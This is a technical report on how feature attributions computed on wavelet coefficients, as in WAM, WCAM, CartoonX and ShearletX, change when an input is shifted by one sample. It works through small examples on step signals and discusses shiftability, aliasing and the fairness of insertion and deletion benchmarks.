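# How feature attributions change when the input is shifted

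## What a shift does to a signal and what an attribution measures

A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides a model's output among the parts of its input. When a model classifies photographs, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map, in which the brightest pixels contributed most to the answer. When a model classifies heartbeats or speech, the parts are the successive samples of a recording. People use these maps to debug neural networks and to check that a tumour detector responds to the tumour and not to a mark in the corner of the scan.

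Attributions can score the coefficients of a Fourier or wavelet transform instead of pixels. Each coefficient measures how much of a certain frequency, or of a certain size of detail, the signal contains. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto et al., 2025) argues for scoring wavelet coefficients because moving from one pixel to the next only changes the position, whereas wavelets separate edges, textures and shapes. However, such scores can change when the input shifts by a single sample, even if the network's output does not.

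### Shifts, offsets and edges

A shift, or translation, moves the whole input by some number of samples or pixels. In a circular shift, values that leave one end re-enter at the other, so shifting the signal (6, 2, 5, 1) one place to the right gives (1, 6, 2, 5). *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) applies circular shifts to electrocardiograms, where the wrapped recording still describes the same heartbeat.

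When a camera turns slightly, however, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters, so the 1 is lost and the first place holds a value that was not in the old signal. Experimenters often fill that place with a zero. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, instead gave their images room to shift by adding a border of zeros, 6 pixels wide around handwritten digits and 10 pixels wide around small colour photographs.

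A constant offset adds the same value to every element without moving any of them. For example, adding 2 turns (6, 2, 5, 1) into (8, 4, 7, 3). Some papers call this a "constant shift", but in this report "shift" always means translation.

### Why an invariant classifier calls for an equivariant explanation

Let T denote the operation of shifting an input. A model f is invariant if f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x, so its output doesn't depend on where the signal is. An attribution method A is equivariant if A(Tx) = T A(x), which means that shifting the input and then computing the scores gives the same result as computing the scores and then shifting them.

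If a network detects an abnormal heartbeat with equal confidence before and after the recording is shifted by ten samples, the evidence for its answer is the same stretch of signal, now ten samples further on. The attribution scores should move with it, because otherwise they would fall on samples that now hold a different part of the signal. Crabbé and van der Schaar use this property, called equivariance, as their test of a faithful explanation. The gradient, the simplest attribution, has it whenever f(Tx) = f(x) for all x, where f is the network and T is the matrix of a circular shift. Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives Tᵀ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x). A circular shift only reorders the samples, so T is a permutation matrix and its transpose is its inverse. Multiplying both sides by T therefore gives ∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x), which means the gradient shifts with the input.

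Both assumptions matter. The invariance has to hold at every input, not just the tested ones, because two functions can agree at a point and have different slopes there. The shift also has to permute the features that the attribution scores. A circular shift permutes pixels, but it does not generally permute wavelet coefficients.

### Gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is simple enough to show what the main methods compute. Its two arguments form a two-sample signal. A circular shift by one place swaps them without changing their product, so f is invariant to the shift.

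At the input (2, 3), the output is 6. The gradient is (x₂, x₁) = (3, 2), which measures how fast the output rises as each input increases slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by its input's value, which gives (6, 6). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this product a reasonable starting point, since people who work with linear models already inspect each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. In a linear model without a constant term, those products add up to the output, but here they add up to 12, twice the output.

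A worse defect of slopes is that they can give a feature no credit for a change it caused. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-variable network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

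Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures contributions against a baseline x′. This is a reference input that stands for the absence of information: often a black image, to which the model ideally assigns a score near zero. The method moves along the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

Aᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

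For the product function and the baseline (0, 0), the point at stage α is (2α, 3α) and the gradient there is (3α, 2α). The average gradient is (1.5, 1), and multiplying it by (2, 3) gives the scores (3, 3). They add up to 6, which equals f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, holds for any reasonably smooth f.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the variables from baseline to input one at a time and averages over the possible orders, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between these answers is "somewhat subjective". *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that integrating along a curved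 path instead of a straight one preserves completeness but may lose the equal treatment of interchangeable variables.

The baseline affects the division too. Replace (0, 0) by (1, 0), where the product is also zero, and the scores at (2, 3) become (1.5, 4.5). They still total 6. Now swap the input:

| Method | Scores at (2, 3) | Scores at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
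| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | (1.5, 4.5) | (2, 4) |

In the first three rows the scores swap along with the input, as they should. In the last row an equivariant method would have returned (4.5, 1.5). The baseline causes the mismatch, because swapping its entries gives a different signal. The function itself is invariant, and no transform is involved. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that gradient-based and perturbation-based methods are equivariant if the shift is a permutation and any baseline satisfies Tx′ = x′. Any image of one uniform value, such as a black image, meets the second condition.

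### What a shift does to Fourier coefficients

The discrete Fourier transform expresses N samples as a sum of waves, where wave k completes k cycles over the length of the signal. The coefficient of wave k is the complex number Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N). Its magnitude |Xₖ| measures the strength of the wave, and its angle, called the phase, determines where the crests fall.

A circular shift by Δ samples multiplies the DFT coefficient Xₖ by e^(−2πikΔ/N). This changes the coefficient's phase by an amount proportional to its frequency but does not change its magnitude, because the factor has magnitude one. Smith (2007) calls this result the shift theorem in *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications*. For example, the signal (1, 0, 0, 0) has the coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1). Shifting it one place changes them to (1, −i, −1, i), which all still have magnitude one.

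The theorem requires the shift to be circular. If (0, 0, 0, 1) is moved one place to the right and the gap is filled with a zero, the signal and all its magnitudes become zero. The stability also has a drawback, because every wave extends over the whole signal. Jacques, Duval and colleagues (2018), in *A Panorama on Multiscale Geometric Representations, Intertwining Spatial, Directional and Frequency Selectivity*, point out that it is hard to tell which part of an image produces a given peak in its spectrum.

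### The wavelet filter bank

Wavelets are waves of short duration, so their coefficients record a position as well as a scale. In practice, the discrete wavelet transform is a filter bank. A low-pass filter averages neighbouring values and a high-pass filter takes their differences. The transform keeps every second output of each filter, then repeats the procedure on the averages it kept.

The oldest and simplest version, the Haar transform, turns a pair (a, b) into a low-pass output (a + b)/√2 and a high-pass output (a − b)/√2. If the signal (6, 2, 5, 1) is treated as circular, the high-pass outputs at its four positions are 4, −3, 4 and −5, each divided by √2. The transform keeps the first and third. It also keeps the low-pass outputs at those positions, 8/√2 and 6/√2, and a second round turns these into 7 and 1. The four samples become one coarse average, one coarse difference and two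 fine differences, from which the inverse transform recovers the signal exactly. With 32 samples and three rounds, there are 16 fine details, 8 medium ones, 4 coarse ones and 4 averages. In images, the filters run along both rows and columns, so each round produces separate details for horizontal, vertical and diagonal structure.

Keeping every second value makes the transform compact. It also ties the transform to a fixed grid. Mouton and colleagues isolate the effect with a filter that adds each value to the one two places further on, applied to a ten-sample signal whose only non-zero values are a 1 followed by a 2:

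| Shift of the input | Every filter output | Every second output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0 0 1 1 |

The full output shifts with the input. When only every second value is kept, moving the input two places moves the thinned output one place, but moving the input one place changes the output's values. The result depends on the grid offset, which is the input's position relative to the values that are kept. Keeping one value in four allows four different outputs, or sixteen for an image thinned this way in both directions. The effect compounds over repeated rounds of a wavelet transform, so after J rounds the coefficients are guaranteed to shift with the input only when it moves by a multiple of 2ᴶ.

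*Towards the One Learning Algorithm Hypothesis* (Mavridis and Baras, 2021) describes the wavelet transform as equivariant to translation because it consists of convolutions, which is correct when the filter outputs at all positions are kept. This is consistent with the statement by Jacques and colleagues that discrete orthogonal wavelet bases are not translation invariant, which is correct once half of those outputs are discarded.

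### Aliasing

Discarding samples can also turn a fast wave into a slow one, an effect called aliasing. For example, a sine that completes three cycles in eight samples has the values 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, 1, −0.71. Keeping every second value leaves 0, −1, 0, 1, and an upside-down sine of one cycle would leave the same four values. Avoiding aliasing requires at least two samples per cycle of the fastest wave present, so three cycles need at least six samples, and here only four remain.

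Shifting the original sine one sample to the right moves the false slow wave three samples to the left. The surviving values are then −0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71.

Wavelet filters separate high from low frequencies only roughly, so some aliasing gets into both sets of coefficients. The inverse transform cancels this aliasing when it recombines the two sets, which is good enough for compression or storage. But an attribution scores the coefficients one by one, before the inverse transform cancels the aliasing.

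### Moving a score from pixels to coefficients

Let z = Wx be the coefficients of the input x. Because the transform is invertible, x = W⁻¹z, and the network's output is a function of the coefficients, f(W⁻¹z). Differentiating with respect to z gives

∂f/∂z = (W⁻¹)ᵀ ∂f/∂x

which is the chain rule and nothing more. Kasmi and colleagues compute it by placing the inverse transform in front of the trained network and differentiating through both, with no retraining. For an orthonormal transform such as Haar, the result is simply the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. They adapt integrated gradients in the same way, with a baseline z₀ and a straight path among the coefficients.

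In the product example, the two Haar coefficients are a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the function becomes (a² − d²)/2. Integrated gradients from zero attribute a²/2 = 6.25 to the average and −d²/2 = −0.25 to the difference. The total is still 6, but it was split equally between the two samples, whereas the average now receives slightly more than the whole total. The difference has a negative attribution because, for a fixed sum, a product is largest when its factors are equal.

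Swapping the samples reverses the sign of d and leaves both scores unchanged. A two-sample signal is a special case, though. In general, a shift acts on the coefficients through the matrix WTW⁻¹. For the Fourier transform, this matrix only multiplies each coefficient by a phase factor. For the decimated wavelet transform, which discards every second output, it usually mixes coefficients from different positions and scales. The matrix is then not a permutation, so equivariance is no longer guaranteed. It is also unclear what equivariance would mean for coarse coefficients spaced eight samples apart when the input moves by one sample. A weaker requirement is that the scale share, the fraction of the total attribution that falls on one wavelet scale, should not change, because moving an object does not add or remove fine detail.

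### Four sources of a changed explanation

When an explanation changes under a shift, the cause may be the network, the boundary, the baseline or the transform. The network is the easiest to check, by comparing f(Tx) with f(x). Many image classifiers are not shift-invariant, so some of the change in the attribution scores may accurately reflect a change in the model's output. The boundary causes changes when the shift pushes content out of the input or brings new content in, or when the filters behave differently near the edge. Circular shifts with circular filtering remove both effects. The baseline causes changes if the shift would alter it, as with (1, 0) above, and using one uniform value everywhere prevents this. If the scores still change once these causes are ruled out, and the pixel gradient shifts with the input, the remaining cause is the transform and its grid.

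## A step signal moved by one sample

An eight-sample signal is long enough to show a wavelet explanation changing when the network, the boundary and the baseline have no part in it. Let the model be half the sum of the squared samples:

f(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₈²)

A circular shift only reorders the squares, so f is invariant at every input. The baseline is all zeros, so shifting doesn't change it. The transform is one round of Haar, which works separately on the sample pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. No pair wraps around the end of the signal, so there is no boundary effect.

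### The calculation

The gradient of f at x is x. Along the straight path from zero to the input, the gradient grows linearly from 0 to x, so its average is x/2 and integrated gradients give each sample the score xᵢ²/2. The Haar transform is orthonormal, so it preserves the sum of squares. This means f is also half the sum of the squared coefficients, and by the same argument a coefficient z gets the score z²/2.

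The input is a step from 0 to 1, first in the middle of the signal and then one sample further to the right:

| | Original step | Shifted by one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Model output | 2 | 2 |
| Sample scores | 0, 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, ½, ½ | ½, 0, 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, ½ |
| Averages | 0, 0, √2, √2 | 1/√2, 0, 1/√2, √2 |
| Details | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/√2, 0, −1/√2, 0 |
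| Scores of the averages | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ¼, 0, ¼, 1 |
| Scores of the details | 0, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, 0, ¼, 0 |
| Fine-scale share | 0% | 25% |

The sample scores move one place to the right, as they should. The fine-scale share goes from nothing to a quarter.

The whole change comes from how the samples are paired. On a circle, the signal jumps up in the middle and down where the end meets the beginning. Before the shift, both jumps fall between pairs, so the two samples in every pair are equal and all the differences are zero. After the shift, both jumps fall inside pairs. A second shift would put them back between pairs and return the share to 0%.

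Both explanations are complete and correctly describe the coefficients they score, but the share assigned to fine detail is not a fact about the pattern. Someone who saw only the first explanation would conclude that fine detail doesn't matter to this model, and one who saw only the second would conclude that it supplies a quarter of the output.

### Other invariant models

Half the sum of squares is an odd thing to want from a model, so it is worth checking that the effect doesn't depend on it. Two other functions are just as invariant. One adds up the samples. The other is a crude edge detector, which takes half the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring samples, including the last and the first. With the same signal, baseline and transform, integrated gradients give:

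| Model | Output at both positions | Share, original step | Share, shifted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the samples | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Half the sum of squares | 2 | 0% | 25% |
| Half the sum of squared differences | 1 | 0% | 100% |

For the plain sum, none of the total moves to another scale, because the gradient is the same at every sample and a constant gradient has no details. The scores of the four averages still change, from (0, 0, 2, 2) to (1, 0, 1, 2). The edge detector is the worst case because its output depends only on the jumps, which the transform describes entirely through the averages at one position and entirely through the details at the next. An invariant model can therefore have a stable wavelet explanation, but its invariance doesn't guarantee one.

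### The condition for stable scores

With an orthonormal transform W, the coefficient gradient is W∇f(x). Because the pixel gradient of an invariant f shifts with the input, this becomes WT∇f(x) after the shift. The scores keep their values and only change places if this equals PW∇f(x), where P is a permutation matrix. Half the sum of squares has the gradient x, which can be any vector, so a guarantee for all invariant models requires

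WT = PW

Shifting the signal and then transforming it must give the same coefficients as transforming it and then reordering the coefficients. This condition is also sufficient for integrated gradients if the shift doesn't alter the baseline, because P then reorders the coefficients and the gradient in the same way at every point of the path. Methods that multiply a gradient by a coefficient also still work if the coefficient changes sign, because the gradient changes sign too and the two minus signs cancel. This is why swapping the samples in the earlier two-sample product caused no problem.

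One round of Haar violates the condition for a shift of one sample. If aᵢ and dᵢ are the average and the detail of pair i, the new detail is

d′ᵢ = (aᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ − dᵢ₋₁ − dᵢ)/2

which mixes four old coefficients. In the step signal every old detail is zero, but the averages rise from 0 to √2 between the second pair and the third, so the new detail there is −1/√2. What the transform had recorded as a difference between two averages now counts as fine detail.

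### Multiples of two, four and eight

A shift by two samples moves whole pairs, so every fine coefficient moves one place. The second round of the transform pairs up the averages from the first, so its blocks are four samples long, and those of the third round are eight. The coefficients at level j are therefore guaranteed to move without changing value only if the shift is a multiple of 2ʲ. For this to hold at all J levels, the shift must be a multiple of 2ᴶ.

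Alnasser and Foroosh (2017), in *Phase-Shifting Separable Haar Wavelets and Applications*, derive how a shift changes the coefficients of the Haar transform. A circular shift by 2ᵏu samples moves the details of level k by u places, those of the next finer level by 2u, those of the level after that by 4u, and so on. For all other shifts, they give formulas that compute the new details as sums and differences of the old coefficients, without going back to the samples. The shift therefore preserves the information but redistributes it among the coefficients, so an attribution that scores them one at a time changes accordingly.

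Three rounds of Haar on the same step, again with half the sum of squares as the model, show the redistribution:

| Shift | Finest details | Middle details | Coarsest detail | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A shift of two samples leaves the finest scale at zero, as the rule predicts, but moves half of the explanation from the coarsest detail to the middle ones. The row for a shift of four matches the first row only because this signal is symmetric. Shifting it by half its length swaps the zeros and ones, which reverses the sign of the coarsest detail but doesn't change its square. In general, the third level needs a shift of eight to match.

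In an image, the horizontal and vertical displacements must both be multiples of 2ᴶ. With five levels, they must be multiples of 32, so only 1 displacement in 1,024 leaves all levels intact. An image 224 pixels wide and high has 50,176 possible circular displacements, and 49 of them qualify. The finest level alone stays intact for 1 displacement in 4. These figures include only the displacements guaranteed to leave the levels intact. How much the scores change at other displacements depends on the image and the model.

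Longer and smoother wavelets have the same problem. Recoskie and Mann (2018), in *Gradient-based Filter Design for the Dual-tree Wavelet Transform*, plot the third-level coefficients of a single step edge for a wavelet from the standard Daubechies family, which has longer filters than Haar. When they move the edge by one sample, the coefficients change significantly. Without decimation, the filter outputs oscillate between positive and negative values around the edge. The decimated transform keeps only some of these outputs, and a shift changes which ones.

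Researchers who remove noise from signals had found the same dependence on position. A common method sets the small wavelet coefficients to zero and inverts the transform, which can leave false ripples beside a jump. Coifman and Donoho, in *Translation-Invariant De-Noising*, observe that the size of the ripples depends on where the jump is. With Haar wavelets and a signal of length n, a jump at n/2 causes essentially none, whereas a jump near n/3 causes significant ones. Haar wavelets divide the signal into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and none of these divisions falls exactly at n/3. The step above has its jump at n/2, which is why its first explanation looks clean.

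### Shiftability

The general theory comes from signal processing and is much older than wavelet attributions. *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992) begins with a signal that is one of the building blocks of a three-level Daubechies transform, so a single second-level coefficient describes it completely and all the others are zero. After the signal is moved one sample to the right, its coefficients are "spread broadly within and across the subbands", where a subband is the set of coefficients at one scale.

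They accept that no transform that discards filter outputs can meet the strong requirement, which is that the coefficients move with the signal at every shift, so they propose a weaker one. A subband is shiftable if the outputs the transform kept in it are enough to calculate the filter's output at any position between them, without using other subbands. The individual coefficients of a shiftable subband may still change when the signal shifts, but the subband's information stays in it.

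They prove that a subband is shiftable if and only if its power, the sum of its squared coefficients, stays the same under every shift of every signal. When the model is half the sum of squares, the attribution score of a whole scale is half the power of its subband. For this model, requiring each scale's score to stay the same under shifts is therefore equivalent to requiring a shiftable transform.

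For an orthonormal transform, shiftability is also enough to keep each scale's total score unchanged for every other invariant model. Let Q keep only the part of a signal at one scale. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients give that scale a total score equal to the inner product of Qx and the average pixel gradient along the path. If the subband is shiftable, then QTx = TQx, so Qx and the average gradient shift together and their inner product stays the same. The condition WT = PW preserves the individual scores.

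Most wavelet transforms lack even the weaker property because of aliasing. A subband is shiftable only if it keeps at least as many outputs as the number of frequencies its filter lets through. Over eight samples, the Haar difference filter lets through seven frequencies, all except the constant one, but the transform keeps only four of its outputs. The standard wavelet transform is critically sampled, meaning that it has exactly as many coefficients as the signal has samples, so it has too few when its filters' frequency ranges overlap.

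The proof by Simoncelli and colleagues also explains the alternation between 0% and 25%. They split the power of a subband into two sums. The first adds the power of each frequency separately, so a shift can't change it. The second multiplies pairs of frequencies that became indistinguishable when the transform discarded outputs, and a shift alters their relative phase. For the step signal, the first sum corresponds to a share of 12.5%, the same share an undecimated transform gives at every position. The second sum lowers that share by 12.5 points to 0% when the shift is even, and raises it by 12.5 points to 25% when the shift is odd.

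To test the practical effect, they tried to recover depth from a pair of random-dot images, one of which has its central rectangle shifted sideways by one pixel. Their program estimated the displacement from a single subband of each image. The depth map was poor when the program used a wavelet subband and good when it used a subband free of aliasing. They argue that a better matching method would not have helped, because the wavelet subband no longer contains the information about the displacement. Anyone who interprets the attributions of one scale in isolation, as published wavelet methods allow, faces the same difficulty.

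### How general the impossibility is

Siebert's *A Linear Shift Invariant Multiscale Transform* cites the 1992 result as showing that aliasing prevents a critically sampled transform from being shift-invariant. That is slightly too strong for the weaker property, shiftability. Simoncelli and colleagues point out that an ideal filter, which passes its own frequency band and blocks all others, gives shiftable subbands without extra coefficients. But such a filter extends over the whole signal, so its coefficients lose the sharp localisation that made wavelets attractive.

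Weber's *On the Translation Invariance of Wavelet Subspaces* identifies exactly which orthonormal wavelets are exceptions. One-sample shifts preserve the subbands at every scale only if the wavelet's spectrum has constant magnitude on a set of frequencies of the smallest possible size and is zero everywhere else. The ideal filter meets this condition, but no wavelet of finite length does. With a finite-length wavelet, even a one-sample shift moves content out of the finest subband. Weber notes that most wavelets used in practice have finite length, including Haar and the Daubechies family.

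*Wavelets Having the Translation Invariance Property of Order N* proves that for any n, there is a wavelet for which one-sample shifts preserve the first n levels but not the next. However, by Weber's result, all of these wavelets are infinitely long.

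## The Wavelet Attribution Method and related wavelet explanations

The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM; Kasmi et al., ICML 2025) scores the wavelet coefficients of images, sound recordings and three-dimensional scans. Its transform is decimated, so its scores depend on the grid offset, as in the earlier step-signal example. The earlier methods WCAM, CartoonX and ShearletX explain image classifiers by changing the coefficients of a wavelet or similar transform and observing the output.

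### How WAM computes its scores

WAM places the inverse wavelet transform in front of the trained network, so that the wavelet coefficients become the inputs. Backpropagation through the network and the transform then computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each coefficient. The absolute value of this derivative is the coefficient's attribution score.

With an orthonormal wavelet, the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) is equivalent to taking the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. *Quantum Nondecimated Wavelet Transform* (2025) describes decimated coefficients as regularly spaced samples of the full filter output. When the input to a shift-invariant network shifts, the pixel gradient shifts with it, so WAM samples the gradient's filter output at different places.

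Raw gradients can fluctuate sharply at fine scales, so Kasmi and colleagues offer two versions of WAM that average them. One follows SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting pixel gradients. WAM also adds the noise to the pixels, but it then applies the wavelet transform to each noisy copy and averages the gradients with respect to the wavelet coefficients.

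Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input leaves the wavelet grid in place, so the attributions can still change when the input shifts. When the model is half the sum of squares, the gradient at a noisy input x + δ is x + δ, which averages to x over many copies. With one round of Haar, the fine-scale gradients of the step signal are then the same as without noise: (0, 0, 0, 0) before the one-sample shift and (1/√2, 0, −1/√2, 0) after it. In absolute values, the fine-scale share rises from 0% to 33%. The same holds for other invariant models. If the noise is independent and equally strong at every pixel, a circular shift doesn't change its distribution, so the averaged gradient is the gradient of a smoother model that is also invariant.

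The other version applies integrated gradients to the coefficients, usually with a baseline of all zeros. This calculation gave the step signal a fine-scale share of 0% in one position and 25% in the next.

Kasmi and colleagues recommend the path-integrated version for comparing scales and the noise-averaged version for finding the important details within a scale. *Feature attribution in the Wavelet domain*, a guide on the project's website, adds that path integration gives more importance to the coarse averages than to the details. One reason is that path integration multiplies the gradient by the coefficient, and the coarse averages of a photograph are usually large.

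### Completeness with Haar wavelets

Kasmi and colleagues prove that the path-integrated scores are complete if the inverse transform is differentiable almost everywhere. To ensure this, they require a smooth mother wavelet, the basic shape that the transform stretches and moves to make all its wavelets. They give the Haar wavelet, which has jumps, as an example that fails this requirement.

The restriction is unnecessary. The inverse transform computes x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …, where each w is a fixed wave and each z is its coefficient. This sum is linear in the coefficients, so its derivative with respect to zᵢ is wᵢ, whatever the wave's shape. A Haar wave jumps between neighboring positions in the image, but the proof only requires smoothness in the coefficients. The step signal confirms this, because its Haar scores add up to the output of 2 both before and after the shift.

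*Application cases of the Wavelet Attribution Method*, another page on the project's website, gives a better condition: completeness carries over to linear, invertible transforms, including wavelets and Fourier. This condition covers Haar, which the paper uses as the reference in its own comparison of wavelets. However, completeness does not make attributions more stable when the input is shifted.

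### WCAM

*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM), which needs no gradients, two years before WAM. WCAM divides the wavelet transform of an image into 28 × 28 cells and multiplies the coefficients in each cell by a number drawn from a quasi-random sequence. The inverse transform turns the result into a perturbed image, which the network classifies. After many repetitions, WCAM estimates each cell's total Sobol index, which is the fraction of the variation in the output that involves that cell, alone or in combination with others.

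The estimate comes from pairs of perturbed images that differ in only one cell. With K cells and N masks, explaining one image takes N(K + 2) classifications, or 6,288 at the default settings of 784 cells and 8 masks.

In a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell covers 8 × 8 coefficients. This grouping hides some small movements within a scale, but attribution can still move from one scale to another. An example uses the earlier step signal, with half the sum of squares as the model, one level of the Haar transform and a separate mask value for each coefficient. A coefficient z then contributes a variance proportional to z⁴. The fine details account for none of the variance before the shift and 10% after it. This is smaller than the 25-percentage-point change for integrated gradients because the fourth power gives more weight to the largest coefficients, which are averages.

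Kasmi and colleagues used WCAM to test whether a network relies on the same scales for all images of the same class of object. They took 50 images from each of 20 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added up the Sobol indices for each scale and orientation. On average, these totals differed as much between two images of the same class as between two random images. They interpret this as evidence that networks are inconsistent in the scales they use.

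Part of that distance could come from the grid. In the step example, the fine share is 0% at half of the positions and 10% at the other half. Two copies of the step at random positions therefore differ by 5 points on average, even though the pattern and the model's output are the same. Using more images would make the average distance more accurate but would not bring it down to zero. The noise level that Kasmi and colleagues plot for comparison includes only the variation from sampling the masks. Comparing each image with shifted copies of itself would measure how much of the distance is due to position.

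### CartoonX

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, look for a small set of wavelet coefficients that is enough for the network to keep its answer. Their method, CartoonX, gives each coefficient a mask value between 0 and 1. A coefficient with the value 1 stays as it is, and one with the value 0 gives way to random noise with the mean and spread of its scale. An optimiser then adjusts the mask over 2,000 steps to minimise

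average change in the output + λ × (sum of the mask values)

where λ determines how strongly the method favours a sparse mask. The result is a simplified image, not a set of scores. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". The CartoonX image looks like a man holding a baby, which suggests what the network had responded to.

The penalty makes CartoonX sensitive to shifts, because the number of coefficients needed to describe an edge depends on where the edge falls on the grid. With three rounds of Haar, the original step has two non-zero coefficients, and the step shifted by one sample has six. Keeping the whole step therefore incurs three times the penalty after the shift. The optimiser may instead drop some of the smaller coefficients, which would blur or distort the edge.

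The image boundary may also matter. CartoonX pads the image with zeros before computing the transform, which creates an artificial edge wherever the image's border is not dark. A shift moves the object relative to this edge as well as to the grid. A shift test would also need repeated runs on the unshifted image, because the random noise can make two runs differ.

Kolek and colleagues did not report a test on shifted images, but they tried several mother wavelets. The explanations were consistent except with Haar, which produced images made of large square blocks. They used a longer Daubechies wavelet for their main results. Longer wavelets avoid the visible blocks but are still placed on a grid.

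### ShearletX

Shearlets are elongated waves that come in many orientations, so they can represent a slanted edge with fewer coefficients than ordinary wavelets need. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) introduced ShearletX, which optimises a mask on shearlet coefficients, in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. ShearletX adds a penalty on the total brightness of the masked image, which removes the blurry patches that CartoonX often left behind. They also applied the new penalty to ordinary wavelets and called the result WaveletX.

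They tested the methods on 500 ImageNet images, measuring the share of the class probability that the masked image retained relative to the share of the image's information it retained. ShearletX did better than WaveletX and smooth pixel masks, but took about five times as long to run.

ShearletX probably uses an undecimated shearlet transform. The paper's main text doesn't specify this, but it names the software, pyshearlab, which normally returns a full-size array of coefficients for each scale and direction. ShearletX's slower running time is also consistent with an undecimated transform. WaveletX uses the standard decimated wavelet transform.

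If so, the two methods differ in two ways. Kolek and colleagues attribute the crisper results of ShearletX to its better representation of edges. Some of the improvement may instead come from removing the grid, because WaveletX must describe an edge with only the coefficients its transform keeps. Testing an undecimated version of WaveletX would separate the two explanations.

### Insertion and deletion

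Kasmi and colleagues evaluated WAM mainly with two measures, insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from an input of zeros, adds the features in order of importance and averages the network's class probability over the steps. Deletion starts from the full input and removes the most important features first. A good ranking gives a high insertion score and a low deletion score, and the difference between them is the faithfulness score.

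They computed these scores on 1,000 ImageNet images for four networks. The averages over the networks are:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM, noise-averaged | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM, path-integrated | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| Pixel gradient | 0.214 | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.179 |
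| SmoothGrad | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |

Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. For one network, EfficientNet, the paper's main table swaps the insertion scores of the two WAM versions. The appendix lists them correctly, since only its values agree with the faithfulness scores.

WAM has a large lead in faithfulness, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The appendix defines insertion and deletion for WAM on wavelet coefficients, whereas most of the competing methods rank pixels. A few coarse coefficients can produce a recognisable blurred picture, unlike a few pixels. The CartoonX study offers some reassurance, because it found that adding wavelet coefficients in random order was no more efficient than adding pixels in random order. A stricter control would add the coefficients in order of size, without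 using the network. WAM has no lead in μ-Fidelity, which measures how well the scores of random groups of features predict the drop in the output when those groups are removed.

The insertion score of a single input can change with its position on the grid. With a three-level Haar transform and a model that outputs half the sum of squares, two coefficients each contribute half of the output for the original step. After the one-sample shift, the output is split among six coefficients. The insertion score, as a fraction of the full output, falls from 0.94 to 0.84, although the ranking is correct in both positions.

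The objects in 1,000 photographs lie at many different grid offsets, so such differences should largely average out and are unlikely to explain a lead of 0.27 over Grad-CAM. However, a good score is not evidence of stability, because WAM ranks the coefficients on the same grid that the test uses to add and remove them. Explanations computed at two different positions can disagree about which scales matter, yet each can score well at its own position.

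The grid should have less influence on another of the paper's tests, which checks whether the highest point of the heatmap falls inside a box around the correct object. A different grid offset may move that point, but the result changes only if the point crosses the edge of the box. On 1,456 photographs, the path-integrated version of WAM succeeded in 59% to 63% of cases, depending on the network, and Grad-CAM in 44% to 53%.

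### The comparison of mother wavelets

Kasmi and colleagues also repeated the insertion and deletion tests with Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets. For images, all three gave the same scores to eight decimal places, about 0.422 for insertion and 0.078 for deletion. They conclude that the explanations do not depend on the mother wavelet.

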